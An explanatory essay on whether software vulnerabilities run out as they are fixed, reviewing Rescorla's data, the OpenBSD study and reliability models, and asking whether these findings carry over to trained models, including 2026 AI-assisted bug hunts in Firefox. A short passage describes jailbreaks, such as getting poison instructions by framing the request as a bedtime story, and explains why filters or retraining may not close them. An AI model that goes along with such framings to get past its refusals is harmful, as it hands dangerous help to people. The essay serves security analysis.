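# Software Vulnerabilities and the Failures of Trained Models: Does Evidence About Running Out of Bugs Carry Over?

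## What has to be true for a pool of flaws to run out

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended, such as reading other people's passwords or taking over the machine. Companies, governments and independent researchers put great effort into finding and repairing vulnerabilities, but people in computer security have disagreed for more than twenty years about how much this helps. Some think each repair leaves one fewer vulnerability, so a program that gets enough attention becomes hard to break into. Others think vulnerabilities are so numerous that the next attacker finds one about as easily as before.

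The same question now arises for trained models, such as image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. As with software, people search for failures and developers repair the ones that are found. How much of the experience with software applies to models depends on how closely models resemble programs in a few specific respects.

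A *fault* is a defect at an identifiable place in a program's code, and a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use. A *failure* is a single occasion when a system does something it should not, whatever the cause. One fault may produce thousands of failures. The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which a system fails, and each fault in a program has its own failure region. A trained model has failures and a failure region, but it is debatable whether it has faults. The looser word "flaw" applies to both programs and models.

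### Sparse or dense

The question's usual form comes from Schneier's essay *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), about whether the US National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it discovers or keep them for spying. Schneier thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every repair improves security, even against a rival who already knows the hole. If they are plentiful, the ones the Americans find and the ones the Chinese find will mostly differ, and a patch makes it no harder for criminals to find another. He wrote that the second case "seems to be true".

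Schneier then qualified this by noting that some holes are much easier to find than others, so different people do find the same ones. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers discovered it independently within two days of each other. That would be a remarkable coincidence if holes were endless and all equally hard to find. He concluded that almost all holes should be fixed.

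A year later, *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) used "dense" instead of "plentiful". Geer argued that fixing one of six flaws is an improvement of about a sixth, while fixing one of six thousand has no detectable value, so the money spent finding it is wasted. Flaws are therefore *sparse* if fixing one noticeably reduces the number left, and *dense* if it does not. *Depletion* is a lasting fall in the number of undiscovered flaws because people fix the ones they find.

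Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, so Geer borrowed two methods of estimating them from wildlife biology. In capture-recapture, a biologist bands and releases 41 frogs, then catches 62 a week later and finds bands on six. If the same share of the whole pond is banded, it holds about 424 frogs (a corrected formula gives 377). For software, two teams examine the same program separately, and the overlap between their lists lets them estimate how many flaws both missed. In the removal method, the biologist catches 78 frogs and keeps them, then hunts again for just as long and catches 57. The drop implies that each hunt catches about 27 per cent of the frogs present, so the pond held about 290 to begin with.

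A program's patch history resembles a removal experiment, in which ecologists estimate an animal population from how quickly the catch falls as they remove animals. Geer reasoned that if patches keep coming at a constant rate, the flaws may be too dense for patching to deplete. But removal methods assume that all the animals are equally easy to catch and that none arrive between hunts, and software breaks both assumptions. Eric Rescorla had already asked in his 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether searching for flaws produces a measurable benefit. His data and a later study of the operating system OpenBSD are the core of the empirical evidence, which people interpret in two ways. The *depleting reading* is that fixing flaws uses up the supply, and the *non-depleting reading* is that no such effect is visible.

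People disagree partly because they don't specify which pool of flaws they mean. A writer on the security blog Errata Security proposed that vulnerabilities are sparse in a heavily studied program such as OpenSSL or the browser Chrome, even though the world has so much code, and adds to it so fast, that fixes don't noticeably reduce the total number of vulnerabilities.

### Repairing a program and repairing a model

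The repair of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library, was a *local fix*, a change that removed the flaw and left everything else the library did the same. An attacker could send OpenSSL a short message labeled as much longer, and OpenSSL would return the message along with whatever lay next to it in the computer's memory. Programmers added a check that the declared length matched the real one, and the hole was gone once users installed the new version.

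A chat assistant may refuse to explain how to make a poison, but explain it when the request comes in the form of a bedtime story. The story is a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help that its training taught it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. With image classifiers, the typical attack is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The developer has no line of code to correct, but can train the model further on stories of this kind paired with refusals. This is a *global update*, a change to parameters that the model's other behaviour also depends on, so it can also affect how the model answers a chemistry student or writes an ordinary bedtime story.

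Alternatively, the developer can put a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller model that blocks suspicious requests or answers. The filter leaves the original model unchanged, so the jailbreak still works whenever the filter lets it through. The easiest remedy is to reword the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Those instructions also apply to harmless conversations, so rewording them can change behaviour there too, and the model isn't guaranteed to follow them.

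### The finite-pool model

The mathematics of running out of faults comes from reliability engineering, which studies accidental failures in places like nuclear plants and telephone exchanges. Bishop and Bloomfield published the version relevant here in 1996, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

A program contains N faults. In ordinary use it meets inputs with certain probabilities, its *operational profile*. The *failure rate* of fault i, written λᵢ, is the total probability per hour of the inputs in that fault's failure region. Whenever a fault causes a failure, somebody finds it and removes it at once. The chance that fault i is still there after t hours of use is then exp(−λᵢ·t), and its expected contribution to the program's failures is λᵢ·exp(−λᵢ·t). Adding up all the faults gives the remaining failure rate:

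λ(t) = Σ λᵢ·exp(−λᵢ·t) ≤ N/(e·t)

A fault with a very high rate has almost certainly gone by time t, and a fault with a very low rate rarely causes a failure. The fault that contributes most to the expected failure rate lies in between. Setting the derivative of the contribution to zero gives λᵢ = 1/t, where the fault contributes 1/(e·t), or about 0.37/t. No fault can contribute more, so N faults contribute at most N/(e·t), which is the bound on the right. An engineer who can estimate N at release can therefore put an upper bound on the failure rate years ahead without knowing any of the individual rates.

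Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with data from several systems, and it held reasonably well. For one set of experimental programs they set the number of faults at 31, the number found in testing, and for the others they used one and a half times the known number. An engineer would not have these counts on release day.

A program might have ten faults, five that each cause failures at a rate of 0.1 per hour and five that each cause them at 0.0001 per hour.

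| Hours of use | Expected faults left | Failure rate per hour | Bound N/(e·t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5005 | none |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.00052 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 4.52 | 0.00045 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 1.84 | 0.00018 | 0.00037 |

After 100 hours the failure rate has fallen by a factor of about 970, and a user can expect a failure about every 1,900 hours instead of every two. Yet half the faults remain. These are almost all of the slow group, and removing half of them would take nearly 7,000 more hours.

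The model also makes Geer's subtraction more precise. Suppose two programs both start out failing 0.5 times per hour, but in one the failures come equally from six faults and in the other equally from six thousand. After 100 hours of use and repair, the first program fails about 0.00012 times per hour. The second still fails 0.496 times per hour, although its owners have fixed some fifty faults. Even in a finite pool, therefore, depletion shows only if the number of failures that people observe and repair is comparable with the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the limiting case of an infinite number of infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction do not change the failure rate.

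The failure rate of a large software system falls roughly as 1/t, far more slowly than the exponential decay expected for any single fault. Engineers first noticed this in IBM's mainframe operating systems, and *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains why. Suppose the faults are sorted into bands by failure rate, with each band covering a factor of e (about 2.7) and holding about k faults. By time t, the faults in the faster bands have been removed and those in the slower bands rarely cause failures, so most failures come from faults with rates near 1/t. There are about k of these, which gives a total failure rate of about k/t.

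The number of faults left falls only with the logarithm of testing time t. With k equal to 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of testing cuts the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.001 per hour and removes about 23 faults, whether 50 remain or 5,000. Brady and colleagues called this a version of Murphy's law, in which debugging removes the fewest bugs consistent with passing the tests. It matched their experience of software development, where a test team reaches diminishing returns, the program goes to a new tester, and the new tester quickly finds several important bugs.

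### The attacker and the count

Ordinary users care about the failure rate, but an attacker does not draw inputs from the operational profile. She reads the code, tries malformed files, and tests cases that ordinary use seldom reaches. She cares about the *search cost*, the time, money or queries needed to find the next working failure. This depends on how many usable faults exist and how visible they are to someone looking for them.

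Suppose an attacker finds each fault in the program with ten faults, common or rare, at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Before any repairs, she needs about ten hours to find her first fault. After the 100 hours of use and repairs that made the program nearly a thousand times more reliable for everybody else, she needs about twenty hours.

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, made the point with two characters. Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computer, and Brian has to stop him. The operating system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to show itself. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year and Brian for 10 million. Paddy finds about one bug in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, which sounds crushing, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is about 1 per cent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, a slip in the arithmetic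 that flatters Brian and leaves the argument intact.)

Anderson saw some ways out for Brian. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers, still far fewer people than Brian has. The part of the system that security depends on could be small enough to rid of bugs completely. Or one change might remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical ones are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated for its data, a new compiler might prevent them all. This last remedy is *class elimination*, a design change that makes a whole kind of flaw impossible, including the instances nobody has found. It works even where flaws are dense.

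### Four assumptions

Depletion protects a system against attackers only if four conditions hold, at least roughly. Bishop and Bloomfield stated versions of the second and third.

For a pool of flaws to run out, it must be finite and someone must be able to count it. A program has a finite number of lines, and so a finite, though possibly large, number of faults. Counting them also requires a rule for deciding when two failures come from the same flaw. In a program, two failures have the same cause if one edit stops both. Models have no rule this clear. A thousand differently worded bedtime-story prompts that all extract the same poison recipe could count as one flaw or as a thousand, and that choice determines whether flaws are sparse or dense. Statisticians can partly avoid the problem by estimating missing mass, the probability that the next failure observed is of a kind not seen before,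 but someone still has to define the kinds.

**Fixes are local.** Removing one fault must leave the failure rates of the others unchanged. Programmers sometimes introduce a new fault while repairing an old one, but Bishop and Bloomfield showed that the theory can allow for this. A fault introduced at time c contributes at most 1/(e·(t−c)) to the failure rate, which soon becomes close to the bound for the fault it replaced. This works because a bad repair adds only one fault, whereas a global update to a model could in principle change thousands of failure regions at once. In the extreme case, every round of retraining would produce a fresh set of N flaws and t would restart from zero. With a round every 1,000 hours, the bound on the failure rate could then never fall below N/(1,000·e). Real training should not be assumed to be that destructive, and how close it comes has to be found by experiment.

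**The system has to stop changing.** New code, new versions and faulty repairs all add flaws, a process called *replenishment*. In a 2019 column for USENIX, a computing association, Geer guessed from rules of thumb that the world writes 100 billion lines of code a year, containing four billion flaws. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* suggested that a product might reach a rough balance in which each release adds enough new code to cancel the gains from fixing the last one. Brady and colleagues had already worked out the corresponding algebra for living species, where mutation keeps supplying defects. In their model, the failure rate falls as k/t towards a floor and stays there.

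The way a system is used can also change. One of Bishop and Bloomfield's data sets came from a telephone exchange whose reliability fell even after long service, apparently because the maker kept installing it at new sites with different patterns of calls. With models, developers also replace all the parameters when they train a successor from scratch.

**Testers find what attackers would find.** This condition applies only to security, since no one plans an accident. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* was an early attempt to treat break-ins like ordinary system failures, and it presented the analogy as tentative. In Anderson's experience, hostile testers do better than paid evaluators. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

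One discovery can also lead to others. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had received little outside attention for some twenty years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. In the model, the rates λᵢ jumped as soon as people knew where to look. Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, criticised most such models particularly for assuming that discoveries are independent. Dependence can also help defenders when it leads to rediscovery, as with Heartbleed. If attackers and defenders are drawn to the same holes, a defender's repairs remove more of what attackers would have found than the raw count suggests.

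### An early statement of the contrast

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) compared vulnerabilities in machine learning with those in ordinary software in *Securing AI*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It came out in March 2022, before chat assistants had a mass audience. Lohn and Hoffman made the comparison because rules for reporting vulnerabilities assume that a report leads to a patch, and they doubted that this would hold for models. They listed four differences.

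Trained models are harder to patch than software. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability with a "relatively simple and localized change to the code", whereas models learn from data and seldom contain an error of that sort. The paper quoted here relies mainly on a competition to harden an image classifier against subtle noise patterns. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. This is strong evidence, but only about one kind of classifier and one kind of attack. The paper's other example is a bug in the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI left alone because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. That example is more dated, because developers can now train an existing model a little further at a small fraction of the cost of starting again,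 which makes price less of an obstacle than side effects.

Many systems will therefore have weaknesses that the vendor knows about and cannot or will not remove. Lohn and Hoffman added that protecting a model against one attack can increase its exposure to another, so a fix may not be local. For example, a defence that stops people from altering an image to hide a tank may make it easier to alter an image so that the model detects a tank that isn't there. They described the evidence for this as early.

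Vulnerabilities can also be specific to each user, because a system that adapts to one person's face or voice may fail on inputs that don't affect other people's copies. In that case, users don't share a pool of flaws that could run out, and no single patch would fix every copy. This applies more to phones that learn their owner's face than to a chat assistant that millions of people use through one company's servers. The developer of such an assistant can change the model for everyone overnight, which most software vendors can't do with their products.

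Lastly, Lohn and Hoffman judged that demonstration attacks on models were less useful in practice than those on software. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, fails if a single camera frame catches it from the wrong angle. Of the four differences, this one has held up least well, since a jailbreak is text that anyone can type into the product. They also conceded that flaws in ordinary computing are not always easy to patch. Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors, took a long time to fix, and the fixes made the machines slower.

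## Rescorla's data and the OpenBSD study: do security holes run out?

In 2004 Rescorla examined more than thirty widely used programs and found no convincing sign that the supply of security holes was shrinking. Two years later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined OpenBSD alone and found a clear decline.

### Rescorla's search for a decline

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* draws on ICAT, an index of known vulnerabilities that the US standards agency NIST maintained. Rescorla downloaded the edition of 19 May 2003 and kept the programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities, which left 1,678 vulnerabilities. ICAT did not record when a vulnerability had entered a program, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected instead.

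Rescorla looked at the data in two ways. To see how single programs aged, he chose four operating system releases with little overlap, counted the holes found in each quarter after release, and fitted a straight line to the counts.

| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities | Slope of the line (reports per quarter, each quarter) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
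| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim a trend. Rescorla also tried an exponential curve, which is what a shrinking pool of equally findable holes would produce, and a Laplace test, which checks whether events are arriving at a steady rate. Neither showed a reliable trend. Three of the four slopes point downwards, so the data weakly suggest depletion but are too limited to confirm it.

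His other approach was to group vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and follow each group as it aged. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. The decline in the 2000 group just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when he added about 100 holes whose versions he had looked up by hand. Rescorla took this kind of change in the result as a sign that he was seeing artefacts of the analysis.

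When Rescorla pooled all the years, the number of holes fell with age, but the data covered only 1997 to 2002, so they could not include a five-year-old hole in a program released in 2000. He took the biased curve at face value to get the best case for depletion, a half-life of about 2.5 years. (He gives three and a half elsewhere in the paper, and the fitted curve implies 2.8.) Severe holes seemed to disappear slightly more slowly than the rest. He concluded that he could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than concluding that the rate was constant.

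Later authors do not always describe these data accurately. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) says that Rescorla examined the web servers Apache and IIS. Both were in his pooled data, but his tests of single releases used the four operating systems above. Ozment and Schechter list the fourth system as Red Hat 6.2 and report a decline for it, perhaps because they used another version of Rescorla's paper.

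### The chance that someone else finds it

Rescorla wanted to know whether finding holes was worth the money. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds one and tells the vendor, who publishes a fix. Publication also tells attackers where the hole is, and since many users patch slowly, break-ins follow. Call their cost C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else finds the hole, nothing happens. If an attacker finds it, he and his friends exploit it in secret at a cost of C_priv until someone notices, and then the public stage follows anyway. With p as the chance of rediscovery by an attacker, telling the vendor reduces the expected damage only if

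p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is one in five, secret exploitation has to do more than four times as much damage as the public stage. Rescorla expected it to do less, because few attackers would know about the hole and one estimate put the average time before a leak at about a month.

Depletion matters because p cannot be larger than the share of all holes that anyone will ever find. If the discovery rate never falls, the supply is effectively endless, p is close to zero, and publishing a hole causes break-ins with almost no benefit to offset them. If the supply shrinks slowly, somebody finds every hole in the end and p is 1, so disclosure mostly brings the damage forward. People generally prefer damage later to the same damage now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, secret exploitation must add at least 12 per cent to the damage done in the public stage before disclosure is worthwhile.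 At 12 per cent a year, it must add at least 52 per cent. Rescorla thought even the lower figure unlikely.

Rescorla found little benefit from disclosure, even though he assumed that everyone who rediscovers a hole is an attacker, which favours disclosure. But he limited his argument to routine reports of new instances of known kinds of hole. He thought research into new kinds, and into automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile.

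Few people had measured p directly, and as late as 2017 the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* found little academic work on rediscovery. The security company Flashpoint quotes an estimate by the American research institute RAND that the chance of two people finding the same secret hole is about 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, other people would find half of a collection of such holes in about twelve years. This supports Rescorla's low p, although holes that stay secret for years may be harder to find than most.

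### The objections of 2004

Rescorla announced the paper on the Bugtraq mailing list in January 2004 and defended it on the Cryptography list in June. Ben Laurie pointed out that an attacker who loses one hole has to find another before he can break in again, however many are left. But where holes are dense, the next one is easy to find.

Most of the other critics attacked the assumption that people find holes in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Cramer (2004), in *Re*, a reply on Bugtraq, observed that discoveries come in waves. Once people had recognised new types of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view, they tested older software for them. Jerrold Leichter gave the example that after someone finds a hole in the code that reads the "To:" line of an email,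 everybody examines that code, and then the code for the other header lines. New tools and techniques also expose hidden bugs. He argued that others are therefore likely to rediscover a hole if it resembles an earlier find or if a new technique uncovered it, and that those holes are the most worth publishing.

Damien Miller made the objection that matters most for depletion. Developers who fix each bug in isolation may well leave many similar ones behind. If they search the whole program for the same type of mistake and fix every instance, one discovery removes many holes, sometimes with no more work than writing a text-search pattern. Miller conceded that some types, such as integer overflows, are too subtle for this, but he thought the approach was working. He asked when anyone had last seen a trivial buffer overflow in the BSD operating systems, which include OpenBSD. He also suspected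 that auditors and attackers are drawn to the same bugs.

Rescorla replied that nobody knew much about the remaining bugs, and that there might be five times as many of the same sort still in the code. Obvious mistakes often survived for years in popular programs, even in obvious places such as the code that reads network messages. He inferred that people had never properly audited those parts, so two finders could think alike and still rarely find the same bug. He accepted that the order of discovery was not completely random and called the matter an empirical question.

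### OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If even this system showed no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either. They studied the 7.5 years from the release of version 2.3 on 19 May 1998 to 17 November 2005, a period with 15 releases about six months apart.

Ozment and Schechter call a vulnerability *foundational* if it was already in the code when version 2.3 appeared. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the period, they found the repair, identified the faulty lines and traced those lines through the project's change records to the release that introduced them. This manual work was slow, but it avoided a weakness in ICAT. In *The Security of OpenBSD*, a shorter account from December 2006, they explain that people who report a hole rarely test more than two or three versions back,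 so old holes look new. Rescorla knew about this error and argued that it exaggerates depletion. The error also puts old holes into the wrong year's group, which makes any trend harder to see.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were foundational, 58 of them reported in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The Laplace test showed a statistically significant decline in the reporting rate by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their checks. Under that model, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or from one every 20 days to one every 42.

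The decline was slow. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities found during the study took more than 2.6 years to find, and because others certainly remained, the true median lifetime is at least that long. In Musa's model the discovery rate eventually falls roughly as 1/t, the slow pattern that Brady and colleagues explained. An exponential decline did not fit the data. The model also gives an estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the foundational holes, but it sets no upper limit on the total number of holes, so that figure is much less certain than the decline itself.

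Ozment had got a more optimistic answer from a smaller data set. In a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), he says the depletion of vulnerabilities began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated.

The count of all holes, including those in newer code, fell much less than the count of foundational ones. Adding up the published figures by release gives this:

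| Six-month periods | Holes in foundational code | Holes in newer code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Middle one | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Last seven | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Reports about old code fell by nearly half, but total reports fell by less than a fifth because new code brought new holes. With this replenishment, the foundational code could become safer while a user who always installed the latest version noticed little difference. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos make the same point when they say OpenBSD's decline does not show convergence to zero. Their proof that vulnerabilities are infinite has less bearing on that decline. It uses a program that adds a new module with five deliberate holes every time it runs, so it applies to an endless supply of new code and not to old code that nobody changes.

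Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020, with 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities. The number of known holes per line of code fell with almost every release, while newly written code showed no steady improvement. Firefox showed a similar pattern. Part of the fall must come from undiscovered holes in the latest releases, since a tenth of OpenBSD's holes lasted more than seven years before anybody fixed them. The 2006 result is stronger evidence because it follows a fixed body of code over time.

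### Why both studies can be right

Rescorla may not have followed some programs long enough to detect a decline. The decline Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD took six years to become statistically significant, and Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. This doesn't explain his results for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, for which he had more than six years of data and over 100 holes each.

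The code also differed. Rescorla believed that most of the holes in Windows NT 4.0 were new in that release. OpenBSD 2.3 contained code from more than 25 years of work on Berkeley Unix, the system it descends from. Its developers had also audited the code extensively before version 2.2 and repaired many holes that were never counted in the statistics.

The hardest difference to assess is search effort. The number of reports depends on how many holes there are, how easy they are to find, and how many people are looking. Reports can halve because half the searchers lose interest, or stay level while the number of holes halves because the number of searchers has doubled. Rescorla had no measure of effort except the number of holes found, which was the quantity he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people examined OpenBSD, for how long or with what skill, and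 they claimed a decline only for the conditions of their study period. The surge in vulnerability disclosures in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. They counted the people who fix holes, who aren't always the people who find them. The result still suggests that a decline in vulnerability counts can reflect a decline in the number of people working on them, although fewer people might be working because there is less to fix.

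Loss of interest probably does not fully explain the fall in reports about OpenBSD's old code. Reports about its newer code rose from 18 to 31 over the same period, so people were still examining the system. They may have shifted their attention to the newer code, but the data cannot settle that. The evidence therefore gives good support for depletion in the old code of one carefully maintained system. It remains possible that vulnerabilities were not running out in the programs Rescorla studied, mainly because his data could not rule that out.

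Several features of OpenBSD probably produced the decline, and a trained model may lack them. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last release had not changed since version 2.3, so a hole removed in 1999 generally stayed removed. The developers audited the system before the count began and kept looking for holes afterwards. Their repairs were also confined to particular lines of code.

A model's developer can search for failures just as persistently, but retraining may change behaviour that earlier repairs had corrected, and a successor trained from scratch keeps none of the old parameters. In these cases, the OpenBSD decline is poor evidence that a model's failures will run out, and it becomes more plausible that they will not. This conclusion has only moderate support, because Ozment and Schechter studied a single system and did not test which of its features caused the decline.

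## Firefox in 2026: the claim that software defects are finite

Ozment and Schechter needed six years of OpenBSD reports before a decline became clear. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made a much bolder claim after a few months of work with language models. It said that a program like Firefox has a finite number of defects and that its developers will soon be able to find them all.

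### From 22 bugs to 271

The work began when Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, sent Mozilla a batch of bug reports. Its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and each report included a short test that reproduced the bug. Anthropic and Mozilla then searched the rest of the browser in the same way. They found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Mozilla fixed the 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148. According to Anthropic, the 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

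Firefox was a hard target because experts had reviewed it for decades and Mozilla had long used fuzzing, which is automatic testing with huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Some of the lesser bugs the model found were the sort fuzzers catch, but it also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and expected a "substantial backlog" of such bugs in widely used software.

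Anthropic then let Mozilla try an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it offered only to selected partners. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found, 180 of them high severity according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro's *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, including one that was 20 years old. It had fixed 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*.

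The jump from 22 to 271 reflects a better model, a better method and more labour. Between the two searches Mozilla built its own system, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on one file, and each had to write and run a test that triggered the suspected bug. Even Opus 4.6 found many more holes when run in this system, and monthly fixes had already risen from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Over 100 people contributed code to the repairs. In the finite-pool model, all three changes raise the rates at which searchers find the remaining faults, so more discoveries need not mean that more faults exist.

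### Mozilla's argument

A zero-day is a hole that attackers can use before the vendor knows about it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues as follows that defenders can eliminate them:

1. The code that an attacker can reach in a browser is extensive but not infinite.
2. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one hole and can spend months of expert effort on finding it. Defenders have to protect everything, with fuzzers that cover some code badly and with few experts.
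3. Mythos Preview reads source code and reasons about it as those experts do. Mozilla found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model cannot.
4. The model also found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.
5. Future models will not uncover kinds of bug beyond human understanding, because people design Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct.
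6. Cheap discovery therefore takes away the attacker's advantage, and defenders can work through the whole supply.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further in an interview quoted in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He said that, as far as Mozilla could tell, the tools could cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs".

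This argument depends more on whether defenders can find every bug than on whether the number of bugs is finite. Anderson's imaginary operating system had a finite number of bugs, one million, and an attacker, Paddy, could still break in. Mozilla's evidence on this point concerns kinds of bug, not individual bugs. A model that can find every kind may still miss most of the individual bugs, just as a proofreader who knows every spelling rule still misses misspelled words. Better evidence would be a repeat search, or a search with a stronger model, that found almost nothing. The comparison with elite researchers also slightly overstates human ability, since an expert who is shown a bug and a working test can understand it far more easily than she could have found it.

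The prediction about future models depends on modularity. If each part of a program has a narrow job and clear boundaries, a reviewer can check it without considering the rest, which limits how strange a bug can be. But one of Mozilla's own examples, a 15-year-old bug in the code for an HTML element called legend, appears only when edge cases in distant parts of the browser coincide. Mozilla also concedes in a footnote that modularity could disappear. As AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for humans to understand, and bugs could become more complex as fast as bug-finding tools improve.

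A trained network lacks this property because nobody assigns a group of its parameters a job that a reviewer could check it against. Researchers can study what parts of a network do, but a developer cannot read one layer and confirm that it is correct. Mozilla's reason for expecting no hidden supply of incomprehensible bugs, which is one of the better arguments that defects will run out, therefore does not apply to models. This does not show that a model's failures are endless.

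### What later searches found

If the April search had found nearly all the flaws, later searches should have found few outside new code. In July Mozilla fixed two critical flaws for which exploit code was already public (The Hacker News, *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws*, 2026). Two flaws are weak evidence about the total, and the autumn releases provide stronger evidence.

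Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity. Mozilla's staff reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Outside researchers found one of the flaws fixed in this release by trying an openly downloadable model on the browser, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Firefox 160 followed two weeks later with more than 100 further security fixes, as Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) reports. OpenAI also claimed that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be among the fixes in Firefox 159 and 160.

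Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to publish many internally found memory bugs under one record and now gives each its own. They warn that counts of records are an unreliable measure of security. The 167 therefore cannot be compared with the number of records in older releases. It is more comparable to April's 423, which is a count of individual bugs. Mozilla has released a version every two weeks since September, and at that pace releases like Firefox 159 would bring about 330 fixes a month. That is fewer than in April but more than ten times the usual monthly number in 2025.

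Fixes to the older versions that Mozilla still maintains hint at how old the flaws are. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports 145 fixes for the long-support edition based on version 153 and 80 for the one based on version 115. If these are largely the same flaws, almost half of the 167 were already in version 115, long before anyone used Claude to search version 148. Either the spring searches missed them, or they were found and left for later. At most 22 can be confined to code newer than version 153, and some of those may be old flaws that Mozilla thought too minor to fix in the older editions.

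By November, Firefox had not run out of vulnerabilities, and new code does not seem to explain most of the new ones. This is evidence against quick exhaustion, but weaker evidence against eventual exhaustion, because Mozilla kept searching and OpenAI brought different tools. A better test would be to apply Geer's capture-recapture method to two models that search the same release independently. The published credits for Firefox 159 can't be used for this because they list only one finder per flaw and add up to exactly 167.

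### Arguments that the supply has no end

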